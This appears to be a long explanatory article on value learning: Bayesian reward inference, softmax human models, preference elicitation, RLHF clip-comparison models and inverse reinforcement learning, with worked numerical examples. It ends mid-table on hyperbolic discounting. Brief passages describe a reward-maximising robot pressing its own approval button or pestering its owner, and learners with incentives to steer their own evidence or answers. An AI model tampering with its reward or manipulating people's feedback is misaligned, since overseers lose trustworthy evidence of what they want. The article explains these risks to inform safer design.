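# Learning human values under goal uncertainty: how priors and assumed dynamics determine what an agent infers

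## What an agent uncertain about its goal has to work with

In value learning, an artificial agent infers what people want from what they say and do, and acts on that inference instead of following a goal its designers wrote down beforehand. Researchers took up this approach because written goals go wrong so easily. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note that it is difficult to specify a reward function (a numerical score for what someone values) that always leads to the behaviour its author intended. They treat even an explicitly stated reward as one more piece of evidence about the intended one. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* adds the aim of outperforming people. An agent that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that has learned what they care about could get them more of it than they could get for themselves.

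### A decision process with the reward left open

The usual way to represent a goal is inside a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time. For example, a household robot might carry coffee from the kitchen to a desk, with a pale rug in between. The states are the possible situations, each described by where the robot is and whether the rug has a stain. The actions are the steps the robot can take. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In this example, stepping onto the rug has a one in ten chance of spilling a little coffee, which stains the rug, but the cup still arrives. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents this as a restriction on the state more than on the world. If something in the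 past still matters, such as a floor mopped a minute ago, the state has to include it.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the robot takes in each situation, and the reward function, written R, assigns numbers to what happens. Suppose delivering the coffee scores 10 and staining the rug scores −60. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, here 0.9, for every step after the first. The delivery is therefore worth 9 if the robot goes straight across the rug, which takes two steps, and 7.29 if it goes round, which takes four. But crossing also carries a one-in-ten chance of an immediate stain, which lowers its expected total from 9 to 3, so the robot should go round.

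Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Crossing has a regret of 4.29 here. For an owner who does not care about stains, the detour is the mistake, with a regret of 1.71. The robot can know the floor plan and the spill rate exactly and still not know which of these two owners it works for. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses "MDP" to mean only the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. This leaves out the reward function, which the agent has to infer.

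### Dewey's value learner

Reinforcement learning, the standard method for training agents by trial and error, conveys the goal through a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. The agent learns to maximise the total. Sutton and Barto's chapter calls the underlying assumption the "reward hypothesis", which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of these rewards.

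An agent that maximises the reward it receives may do so in ways its designer did not intend. Suppose the owner presses a "well done" button whenever the coffee arrives safely, and the robot maximises presses. It could get them by serving coffee well, but perhaps also by pestering the owner, and a sufficiently capable robot could press the button itself. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* addresses this partly by defining the computation of reward as outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will, and partly by warning designers that the rewards must truly indicate what they want done. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that this is inadequate for agents far more intelligent than people. Their goal would still be to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal, so their actions would often conflict with what people want.

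Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores a whole history of actions and observations, together with a probability for each function given any history. (A utility function over histories does the same job as a reward function, and the difference matters little here.) The agent then values an action as follows, where h runs over the histories that might result and U over the pool:

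value of an action = Σₕ P(h | action) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The inner sum is the score of a history, averaged over possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given that history. A button press is now an observation in h. It can raise or lower the probability of a utility function, but the agent no longer maximises presses. If the designers have specified P(U | h) sensibly, a press by the robot's own gripper is not evidence about what the owner wants, so it doesn't change those probabilities. Dewey claimed that value learners could learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that someone first tells them what counts as evidence about it. The designers no longer have to write down the goal, but they still have the hard task of specifying what counts as evidence about it, and a poor specification can give the agent an incentive to steer its own evidence.

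The community reference page *Value Learning* shows that Dewey's proposal was theoretical by comparing his agent to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which has unlimited computing power and weighs all computable environments. The original AIXI maximises a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a wider class of utility functions over histories. Even defining this extension takes some care, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and the theory must specify what such a fragment is worth.

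### Bayes' rule for values

Most later work keeps Dewey's pool of candidate goals and makes the evidence part explicit. If R is a candidate reward function and the data are things people have said or done, then

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate and rescales the products so they add up to 1. The rescaled values are its posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the candidates after taking the evidence into account.

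P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before any evidence. One possible source for it is data from other people. *Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper from decision analysis, criticises traditional decision theory for ignoring uncertainty about a user's utilities, and uses a database of utilities reported by other people to estimate how utilities are distributed. A prior can also assign higher probability to reward functions with shorter descriptions.

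The human model, P(data | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would give the observed answer or take the observed action. It encodes how rational the person is and what kinds of mistakes they make.

The third input is the dynamics, which do not appear in the formula because they are part of the human model. People choose actions for their consequences, so to estimate how likely someone is to cross a rug, the agent needs to know what crossing it does.

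The most common human model is softmax choice, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′ on offer. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows they come to pick the best option every time, and then, as Jeon and colleagues point out, each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward function on which some other option would have been better.

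Researchers use the exponential form partly for convenience, but there are also arguments for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that softmax satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what else is available. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a smaller β. The model remains standard, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses it for people who are still finding out what they like. That paper stresses that softmax describes a failure to optimise and is not itself a model of learning. It therefore adds a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward gets closer to the truth over time.

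### A worked example

Suppose a person can choose A or B, and the agent considers two possible goals. B is worth 1 under both goals, while A is worth 2 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2. Let β be 1. The probability of choosing A is then e²/(e² + e¹), about 0.73, under goal 1 and e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), about 0.27, under goal 2. Now the agent sees the person choose A.

With a prior of 0.5 on goal 1, the posterior is (0.73 × 0.5)/(0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or 0.73. With a prior of 0.1, the same observation gives only 0.23, and a second choice of A raises that to 0.45. Each choice of A multiplies the odds on goal 1 by e, about 2.7, whatever the prior. These factors can be multiplied together because the model treats the person's choices as independent once R is fixed. The multiplier depends on β. For a more reliable chooser, with β = 3, it would be about 20, so one choice would shift the odds as much as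 three do here.

The agent averages each option's value over the two goals, weighted by their probabilities, and fetches the option with the higher average. With a probability of 0.73 on goal 1, A is worth 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 0 = 1.46 on average and B is worth 1 (both goals value it equally), so the agent fetches A. The agent that started from 0.1 has seen the person choose A twice, but it still puts the average value of A at only 0.90, so it fetches B. Seeing more choices of A would lead it to fetch A instead, because the two goals predict different behaviour. When two reward functions predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change the prior odds between them.

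The rug example shows how assumed dynamics affect what the robot infers. Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether its owner minds stains, then sees her carry her own cup across. If the robot assumes that she spills on one crossing in ten, and models her as a softmax chooser with β = 1, it expects her to cross about 1% of the time if she minds stains and about 85% of the time if she does not. It concludes with 98% confidence that she does not mind. But if she in fact spills only once in a hundred crossings, she would cross about 75% of the time even if she minded. The correct posterior is then 53%, barely above the robot's prior of 50%.

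### Acting on the average

Choosing by average reward works for whole policies as well as for single choices. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, given a distribution over reward functions, the policy with the smallest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, the policy's value is a weighted sum of the state rewards, with weights that reflect how often and how soon the policy visits each state. Its average value over the distribution therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so the agent can average the rewards first and then plan.

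The mean reward may not match any possible owner's reward. If the robot gives probability 0.4 to the owner who minds stains, the mean score for a stain is −24, which is wrong for both owners but still leads to a sensible decision. Crossing is worth 9 − 2.4 = 6.6 and going round is worth 7.29, so the robot takes the detour even though it thinks the owner probably does not mind stains. A robot that acted only on its most probable goal would cross. The theorem assumes that the belief stays fixed while the agent acts. If the robot could ask first, it would also have to weigh the value of the answer.

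The reward models behind today's language models mostly keep a single estimate of the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. The dynamics are known exactly, but the reward is not, because the environment supplies no score for being helpful. Developers therefore collect human judgements, typically about which of two answers is better, and train a neural network to assign scores that make those judgements as probable as possible, usually under softmax choice with two options. This method uses the human model from Bayes' rule but leaves out the prior and the posterior distribution over rewards. Jeon and colleagues explain that the full update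 is often intractable, and that much work on reward learning uses this maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

An agent acting on a fixed belief needs only one reward function, the posterior mean. The maximum-likelihood estimate is generally a different function, and Ramachandran and Amir warn that even the most probable reward function represents the posterior poorly when the posterior has several separate peaks. A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. A score based on thousands of consistent judgements looks the same as one the network has extrapolated from a handful, so the agent can't tell from the score when another question would be worth asking.

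### Why a goal is not like a fact

Bayes' rule is the same whether the unknown is a spill rate or a reward function, but the robot can check its guess about the spill rate in a way that it can't check a guess about values. If it expected one spill in ten and the truth is one in a hundred, a few hundred crossings will make the error plain. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out the next day whether it rained.

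The robot gets no such verdict on a guess about R. If it crosses the rug and leaves a stain, and the owner says nothing, she may not mind, she may be polite, or she may not have seen the stain yet. Each explanation is a different human model and leads to a different update from the same silence. Asking her would give better evidence than silence, but the robot would still need a human model to interpret her answer. The robot can observe stains and delivery times but not the 4.29 of regret, because computing that requires the true reward function.

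The robot can use later observations to test its predictions of what its owner will do, but this tests the reward function and the human model jointly. An owner who keeps crossing the rug may be indifferent to stains, or may hate them and be careless. If both accounts predict the same crossings, observing more crossings cannot distinguish them, even though they call for opposite behaviour from the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this ambiguity remains however many environments a person's policy is observed in, and that resolving it requires normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

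People contradict themselves so often that one could doubt there is a true R. A reply in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* is that one could in principle rank all possible courses of action, take the best, and call any utility function that recommends it the true one. Another participant found this no clearer, since "best" is itself a normative word, and whoever did the ranking would face hard judgement calls with no independent standard for detecting mistakes. The reply may well be enough to defend the idea that a right answer exists, but it does not give the agent a way to check its guess against that answer.

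## Inferring values from people's answers

Asking people is the most direct way to learn what they value, and it lets the agent choose which evidence to collect. The agent still updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, but the human model differs between kinds of question.

### How an answer changes the agent's beliefs

In the earlier example, A is worth 2 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, while B is worth 1 under both. If the agent starts at even odds between the two goals and asks a softmax chooser with β = 1 "A or B?", the answer "A" raises the agent's probability for goal 1 to 0.73, and "B" lowers it to 0.27.

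The agent needs a different human model for ratings, because the person now reports a number. Suppose the agent assumes that a rating is the option's value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the person rates A at 1.5. That is 0.5 below A's value under goal 1 and 1.5 above its value under goal 2. The smaller error is about 2.7 times as likely under the bell curve, so the posterior for goal 1 is again 0.73. But if the person adds 1 to every rating, the correct posterior is 0.27. Comparisons avoid this problem because softmax choice depends only on the difference in value between the options, which stays the same when 1 is added to both.

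People can also state a value almost directly. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, uses the standard gamble, a question from decision analysis. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The system asks whether the user would prefer some outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with, say, 50% probability and the worst otherwise. A consistent user chooses the certain outcome if its utility is at least 0.5. Boutilier allows for mistakes at a fixed rate, 3% in his experiments. If the system began by treating every utility between 0 and 1 as equally likely, seeing the user choose the certain outcome once would leave it 97% sure that the utility is at least 0.5. A fixed error rate is convenient, but it implies that people are as likely to make a mistake when the options are nearly equal as when one is clearly better.

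### What a question is worth

Before the agent asks anything, it can expect a value of 1 whether it fetches A or B. Suppose it can ask a question that the person is certain to answer correctly. Half the time it learns that goal 1 is right and fetches A, worth 2. Otherwise it fetches B, worth 1. Its expected value rises to 1.5, so the question is worth 0.5.

A softmax chooser's answer is worth less. With β = 1, the agent fetches A after the answer "A", for an expected value of 1.46, and B after the answer "B", for an expected value of 1. The two answers are equally likely, so the overall expected value is 1.23 and the question is worth 0.23. With β = 3, the overall expected value would be about 1.45. The agent should ask if the question is worth more than the burden it puts on the person, though some learning rules also give an agent reasons to avoid questions or steer the answers.

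An answer has value in this sense only if it can change what the agent does. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.1 for goal 1 still fetches B after two answers of "A". A third "A" raises the probability to 0.69, and the agent switches to A. Asking once or twice is therefore worth nothing, but asking three times is worth about 0.02.

Boutilier built his method around this difficulty. He treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and keeps a probability distribution over it. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question, which incurs a penalty, and updates its beliefs from the answer, or makes its final decision, which ends the process and yields a reward equal to the decision's value to the user. A good policy chooses questions partly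 by considering which follow-up questions each possible answer would make worthwhile. An earlier method by Chajewska, Koller and Parr was based only on the immediate value of a single question.

In one of Boutilier's examples, six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility about 0.95) and cares little for the other four (about 0.05), but the system doesn't know which pair the user loves. It can bet on any neighbouring pair, with an even chance of getting either outcome, or take a seventh outcome worth about 0.75 for certain. If it asks whether the user loves outcome 1 and gets a truthful yes, two pairs are still possible. A bet on either is worth 0.725 on average, so the safe outcome is still better. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that evaluates each question on its own asks nothing. Yet with truthful answers, three questions are always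 enough to find the pair, which raises the utility from 0.75 to 0.95, minus 0.02 for each question.

Boutilier's planner does ask a question in this situation, but the preliminary implementation often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he attributed to crude approximations. He tested it on computed examples, not people.

### Choosing questions for robots, 2018–2020

Planning whole sequences of questions takes a lot of computation, and roboticists working on the problem in the late 2010s mostly chose one question at a time. A popular rule, volume removal, favoured comparisons whose result the robot could not predict. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that such comparisons are often too hard for people. A robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better,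 and few people could say. The paper also proved that showing the same motion twice is an optimal question under this rule, because the person can only pick at random and the robot cannot predict the answer.

Their alternative was to maximise information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function, and it is large when the person finds the choice hard. For the A/B question at even odds with β = 1, the gain is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. For two identical options, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

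Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with simulated users in four environments, and information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all of them. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

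But a question can yield information without having any value for the agent's decision. With a prior of 0.1, the A/B question yields about 0.06 bits, although a single answer cannot change what the agent fetches. A robot that seeks information would therefore start asking questions in Boutilier's example, where a system that looks only one question ahead for value asks none. But the robot could also ask about details that affect no decision. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot stop once no remaining question yields enough information to justify the burden of asking it, so someone has to decide how much burden a bit justifies.

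In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) combined comparisons with demonstrations, in which the user steers the robot through the task. Fifteen participants each trained a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system overall. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and from demonstrations alone the robot sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it never reached for the goal. The study chose its comparisons by volume removal, so it tested the combination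 but not the newer rule, information gain. The paper also corrected a 2019 claim that always asking the most informative question comes provably close to the best sequence of questions, since information gain offers no such guarantee.

Questions can also be about reward functions themselves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds on an earlier method that treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about what works in the training environment. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward function of a flight-booking agent until it picks the flight she wants, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. The active method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite,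 but her choice between them helps show whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, which knowing her favourite could not.

In tests with simulated designers, randomly chosen questions that offered only a few reward functions led to lower regret in new environments than the original method, after as few as five questions. Actively chosen questions reduced regret further. But Mindermann and colleagues generated the answers from the same softmax model, with the same β, that the learner assumed, so the learner's model of the human was correct by construction. When they made the true reward quadratic and the learner considered only linear rewards, the learner became confident but still had high regret.

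### How people judge a stretch of behaviour

A common way to ask people about their values is to show them two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. To interpret the answer, the learner must assume how people score a clip. The most common assumption is that they use partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. The learner then models the choice as a softmax over the two scores. Partial return ignores everything that happens after the clip ends.

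An alternative is to score a clip by its regret, or how much worse its decisions were than the best ones available. A delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains agents on human judgements of their behaviour.) A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, so its best possible total is 44, and it can collect a coin only once.

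| Clip | Partial return | Best total still available afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 47 | 0 |
| Three moves away from it, collecting a coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |

With β = 1, a person who judges by partial return picks the coin clip 73% of the time, while a person who judges by regret picks the direct clip more than 99% of the time. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner will tend to conclude that the squares on the way to the destination are rewarding in themselves.

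The difference between the two models largely disappears in language model training, where people usually compare single responses. The difference matters for longer tasks, in which a response or action is only one step.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know the best total reward still available from each state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers what happens when they don't. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes that she does too, can explain her choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

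Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring clips by what they call the bootstrapped return:

score = rewards within the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The learner estimates R and V together, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken V without changing R. It can separate the two because V counts once, at the end of the clip, while rewards count at every step. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out, and a preference between them can only reflect the rewards.

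Their alignment theorem assumes that some reward function represents what the person wants over the long run, and that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue. She imagines every continuation using the same fixed picture of the dynamics and the agent's policy, in which the starting point eventually stops mattering. Under these assumptions, if R and V fit all her comparisons, then R ranks long-run outcomes as she does, even if her picture is wrong.

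In a simulation, two people shared a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. That test used only pairs of clips with different final states, and learning was faster with only pairs that had the same final state.

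The bootstrapped model also recovers the right reward if people judge by partial return, since V can be zero everywhere. A partial-return model is not guaranteed to recover the right reward if people judge by bootstrapped return. If people judge by regret based on mistaken beliefs about the environment, even the bootstrapped model can infer the wrong reward. Similar mistaken beliefs also complicate inference from people's own actions.

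A person's forecast depends on the agent as well as the environment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a clumsy one, perhaps after the clip has ended. Someone who prefers the cliff road may be in a hurry or may trust the car. The paper's model therefore scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved as the annotator expects.

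Dandekar and colleagues also argue that annotators should hold whichever accurate belief about the agent's abilities leads to the best policy after training. With unlimited, noise-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy, annotators should assume perfect behaviour. With limited data or a limited agent, that assumption can favour routes the trained agent cannot handle. In simulations, beliefs close to the recommended belief typically gave the best results. In their human study, priming people to expect different abilities from the agent led to a statistically significant change in their preferences.

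This standard concerns training a good policy, which is not quite the same as inferring values. Estimating someone's expectations may be enough to learn what they want. The bootstrapped model does this, since its V can include expectations about the agent's skill. But the theorem requires one fixed set of expectations about the future, and annotators may well change theirs between questions as they watch an agent improve or after they see it crash.

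### Bringing answers closer to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model that the learner assumes, rather than improve the human model. They taught participants the reward function of a grid game, so the correct R was known, and then collected comparisons of short clips. The learner saw only the comparisons. To influence the answers, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to work it out, or only changed the question. The table shows the percentage of choices that a noise-free version of each model predicted, and whether the learned reward produced near-optimal behaviour more often than in the control group.

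| What changed | Target model | People (treated / control) | Choices predicted (control → treated) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Score displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
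| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question wording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

(Change in expected return adds the clip's rewards to the change in the best total available, so it counts luck as well as decisions. Without chance it ranks clips exactly as regret does.)

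In the games without chance, regret always predicted the control groups' answers better than partial return did, which is decent evidence that people consider what would happen after a clip ends. These games can't show whether regret or the bootstrapped return describes people better, because the researchers had taught participants how the game works, and both measures predict much the same answers from someone with correct beliefs about the future.

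Displaying the scores had a large effect, but it requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Changing the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well regret fitted the answers. In the game with chance, neither new wording significantly moved answers towards its target, and the wording meant to move them towards change in expected return moved them towards regret instead.

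Most of these groups were small. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment, mostly for failing checks of comprehension or attention. In the training experiment, they excluded only one person from the regret group but nine from each of the other two. They also treated hundreds of choices by about ten people as separate data points in their significance tests, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

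### Does a better fit mean better inference?

These interventions are meant to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. If the learner must assume some model of how people answer, answers that follow that model more closely should lead to better updates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked this against the true reward function, and the learned reward was better in eight of the ten comparisons.

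But fit and inference did not always improve together. Training people to use partial return made their answers much more predictable but the learned reward worse, although the paper concludes that all the training interventions helped. The researchers attribute this to problems with identifying rewards from partial return. One known problem is that adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the scores of two equally long clips equally, so comparing the clips cannot reveal the constant. Yet the constant can determine whether the van should finish its delivery or keep driving forever. Conversely, training people to use regret in one game did not improve the fit in another, but the learned reward still improved.

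Whether the values stay fixed is also harder to establish outside the laboratory. In the training experiment, the researchers had taught participants the point values. Those trained on partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", and those trained on regret were asked which had the highest "biggest possible final score". When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the partial return group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the regret group 6.3. The experiment tests whether people can apply a scoring rule to a goal they have been given, but someone judging a robot in her own home has no such list of points.

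A model of how people answer can also be easy for them to follow and still leave out much of what they know. A chess player who cares only about winning and is told to consider only immediate outcomes should rate almost any two clips from the middle of a game as equal. Her answers would fit the partial return model perfectly but give the learner almost no information. If she judged the quality of the decisions instead, her answers would be far more informative, but the learner would have to account for her mistakes about chess.

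It may therefore be better to ask more than one kind of question and interpret the answers to each with a separate model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest for future work. In their lottery example, a person prefers winning to losing when she compares outcomes, but considers buying a ticket a mistake when she compares decisions.

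## Inferring values from observed behaviour

A robot can watch its owner carry cups all day without taking up her time, as questions would. Given the dynamics and a person's policy, or a sample of her actions, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that accounts for them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found that there can be many. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every policy equally good. An IRL method therefore needs a way to choose among the candidates, as well as a model of the person.

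### Three human models

Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Later maximum-margin methods, which built on this idea, assume that the person acts optimally and that their behaviour is clearly better than any alternative. Suppose the owner walks from the kitchen to the desk ten times, crossing the rug on eight trips and going round it on two. Both routes can be optimal only if they are equally good, and then neither has any margin over the other. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behaviour fails to fit the assumption quite often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the learner's model of the environment leaves something out.

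Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, allows for human mistakes. It assumes the person makes a softmax choice at every step, picking an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q\*), where Q\* is the total reward she could expect if she took that action and then behaved optimally. She may therefore make a mistake at any step, but she values each action as if she would make none afterwards. The learner keeps the full posterior over reward functions rather than choosing one.

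Maximum-entropy IRL applies softmax to whole paths instead of single actions. It describes a path by its feature counts, such as the number of steps and the number of rug crossings, and gives each feature a weight. A path's reward is the weighted sum of its counts. When actions have certain outcomes,

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of counts, θ is the list of weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the person's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path for any reason beyond its features.

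Whether softmax applies to actions or to paths can change what the learner infers. In an example from the same paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 start out together and split later, while route 3 is separate from the beginning. Softmax over paths gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over actions gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, because the driver first chooses between two roads. If a driver uses each route a third of the time, both models can fit her trips perfectly, but they infer different values. A path-based learner infers that she values the routes equally. An action-based learner with β = 1 infers that route 3 is worth 0.69 (ln 2) less to her than the others, because under that model she would take it half the time if she valued them equally.

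### What the maximum-entropy gradient does

The maximum-entropy learner adjusts its weights to make the observed paths as probable as possible. For each feature, the direction of adjustment is

gradient = observed feature count − expected feature count

The observed count is how often the person does something, on average. The expected count is the average over the paths that the learner predicts with its current weights. The learner raises the weight of anything the person does more often than predicted and lowers the weight of anything she does less often, until the observed and expected counts match.

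In the rug example, crossing takes two steps and going round takes four. With both weights at zero, the learner considers the routes equally likely, so it expects an average of 0.5 crossings and 3 steps per trip. The owner averages 0.8 crossings and 2.4 steps, so the gradient is +0.3 for crossings and −0.6 for steps. Following the gradient leads the learner to weights of about 0.28 per crossing and −0.55 per step, which correctly predict that she crosses 80% of the time. These weights imply that she likes walking on the rug, but weights of −1 and −1.19 fit her trips equally well and imply that she dislikes it. Every crossing on this floor plan also saves two steps, so her trips can't show how much of her preference for crossing comes from the rug and how much from the shorter route.

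Computing the expected counts requires the dynamics. Listing every path quickly becomes impossible, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible end points to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to count how often the person would visit each state. When actions have uncertain outcomes, they assume, as an approximation, that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. That would be a poor assumption for an owner who goes round the rug because she might spill.

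If a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot that matches her average feature counts earns the same total reward as she does, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of matching to get close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though their algorithm may never recover that function. This result is useful for a robot that only has to do what the person does, but much less so for one that is meant to do better than her or to work in a different house.

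Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They held back 7,403 trips and compared each method's predicted route with the one the driver took. Maximum entropy predicted a route covering at least 90% of the actual distance on 53% of trips, compared with 50% for softmax over actions, 47% for maximum margin and 43% for predicting the fastest route. Because the drivers' actual values were unknown, the test could measure only how well each method predicted routes.

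Transport researchers have long fitted similar models. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that, under stated assumptions, maximum-entropy IRL and two standard families of logit choice models rest on the same recursive equation. They warn that a reward function can reproduce the routes people take today but fail to predict how they would respond to a toll or a road closure.

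### When a lapse looks like a preference

All three human models allow for random errors at most, but many human errors follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

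Evans and colleagues added two kinds of systematic error to the softmax model: false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open, and hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, she switches to the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee such reversals, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid temptation.

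Consider a naive walker on her way to a vegetarian café. Three steps along the street is a doughnut shop, and the café is two steps beyond it. A doughnut is pleasant at first and unpleasant one step later, while the café is moderately good at both times. With k = 1, her valuations are:

| | On arrival | One step later | Undiscounted total | Value from the start | Value from the shop door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
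| Doughnut | 10 | −8 | 2 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Café | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.24 | 2.33 |

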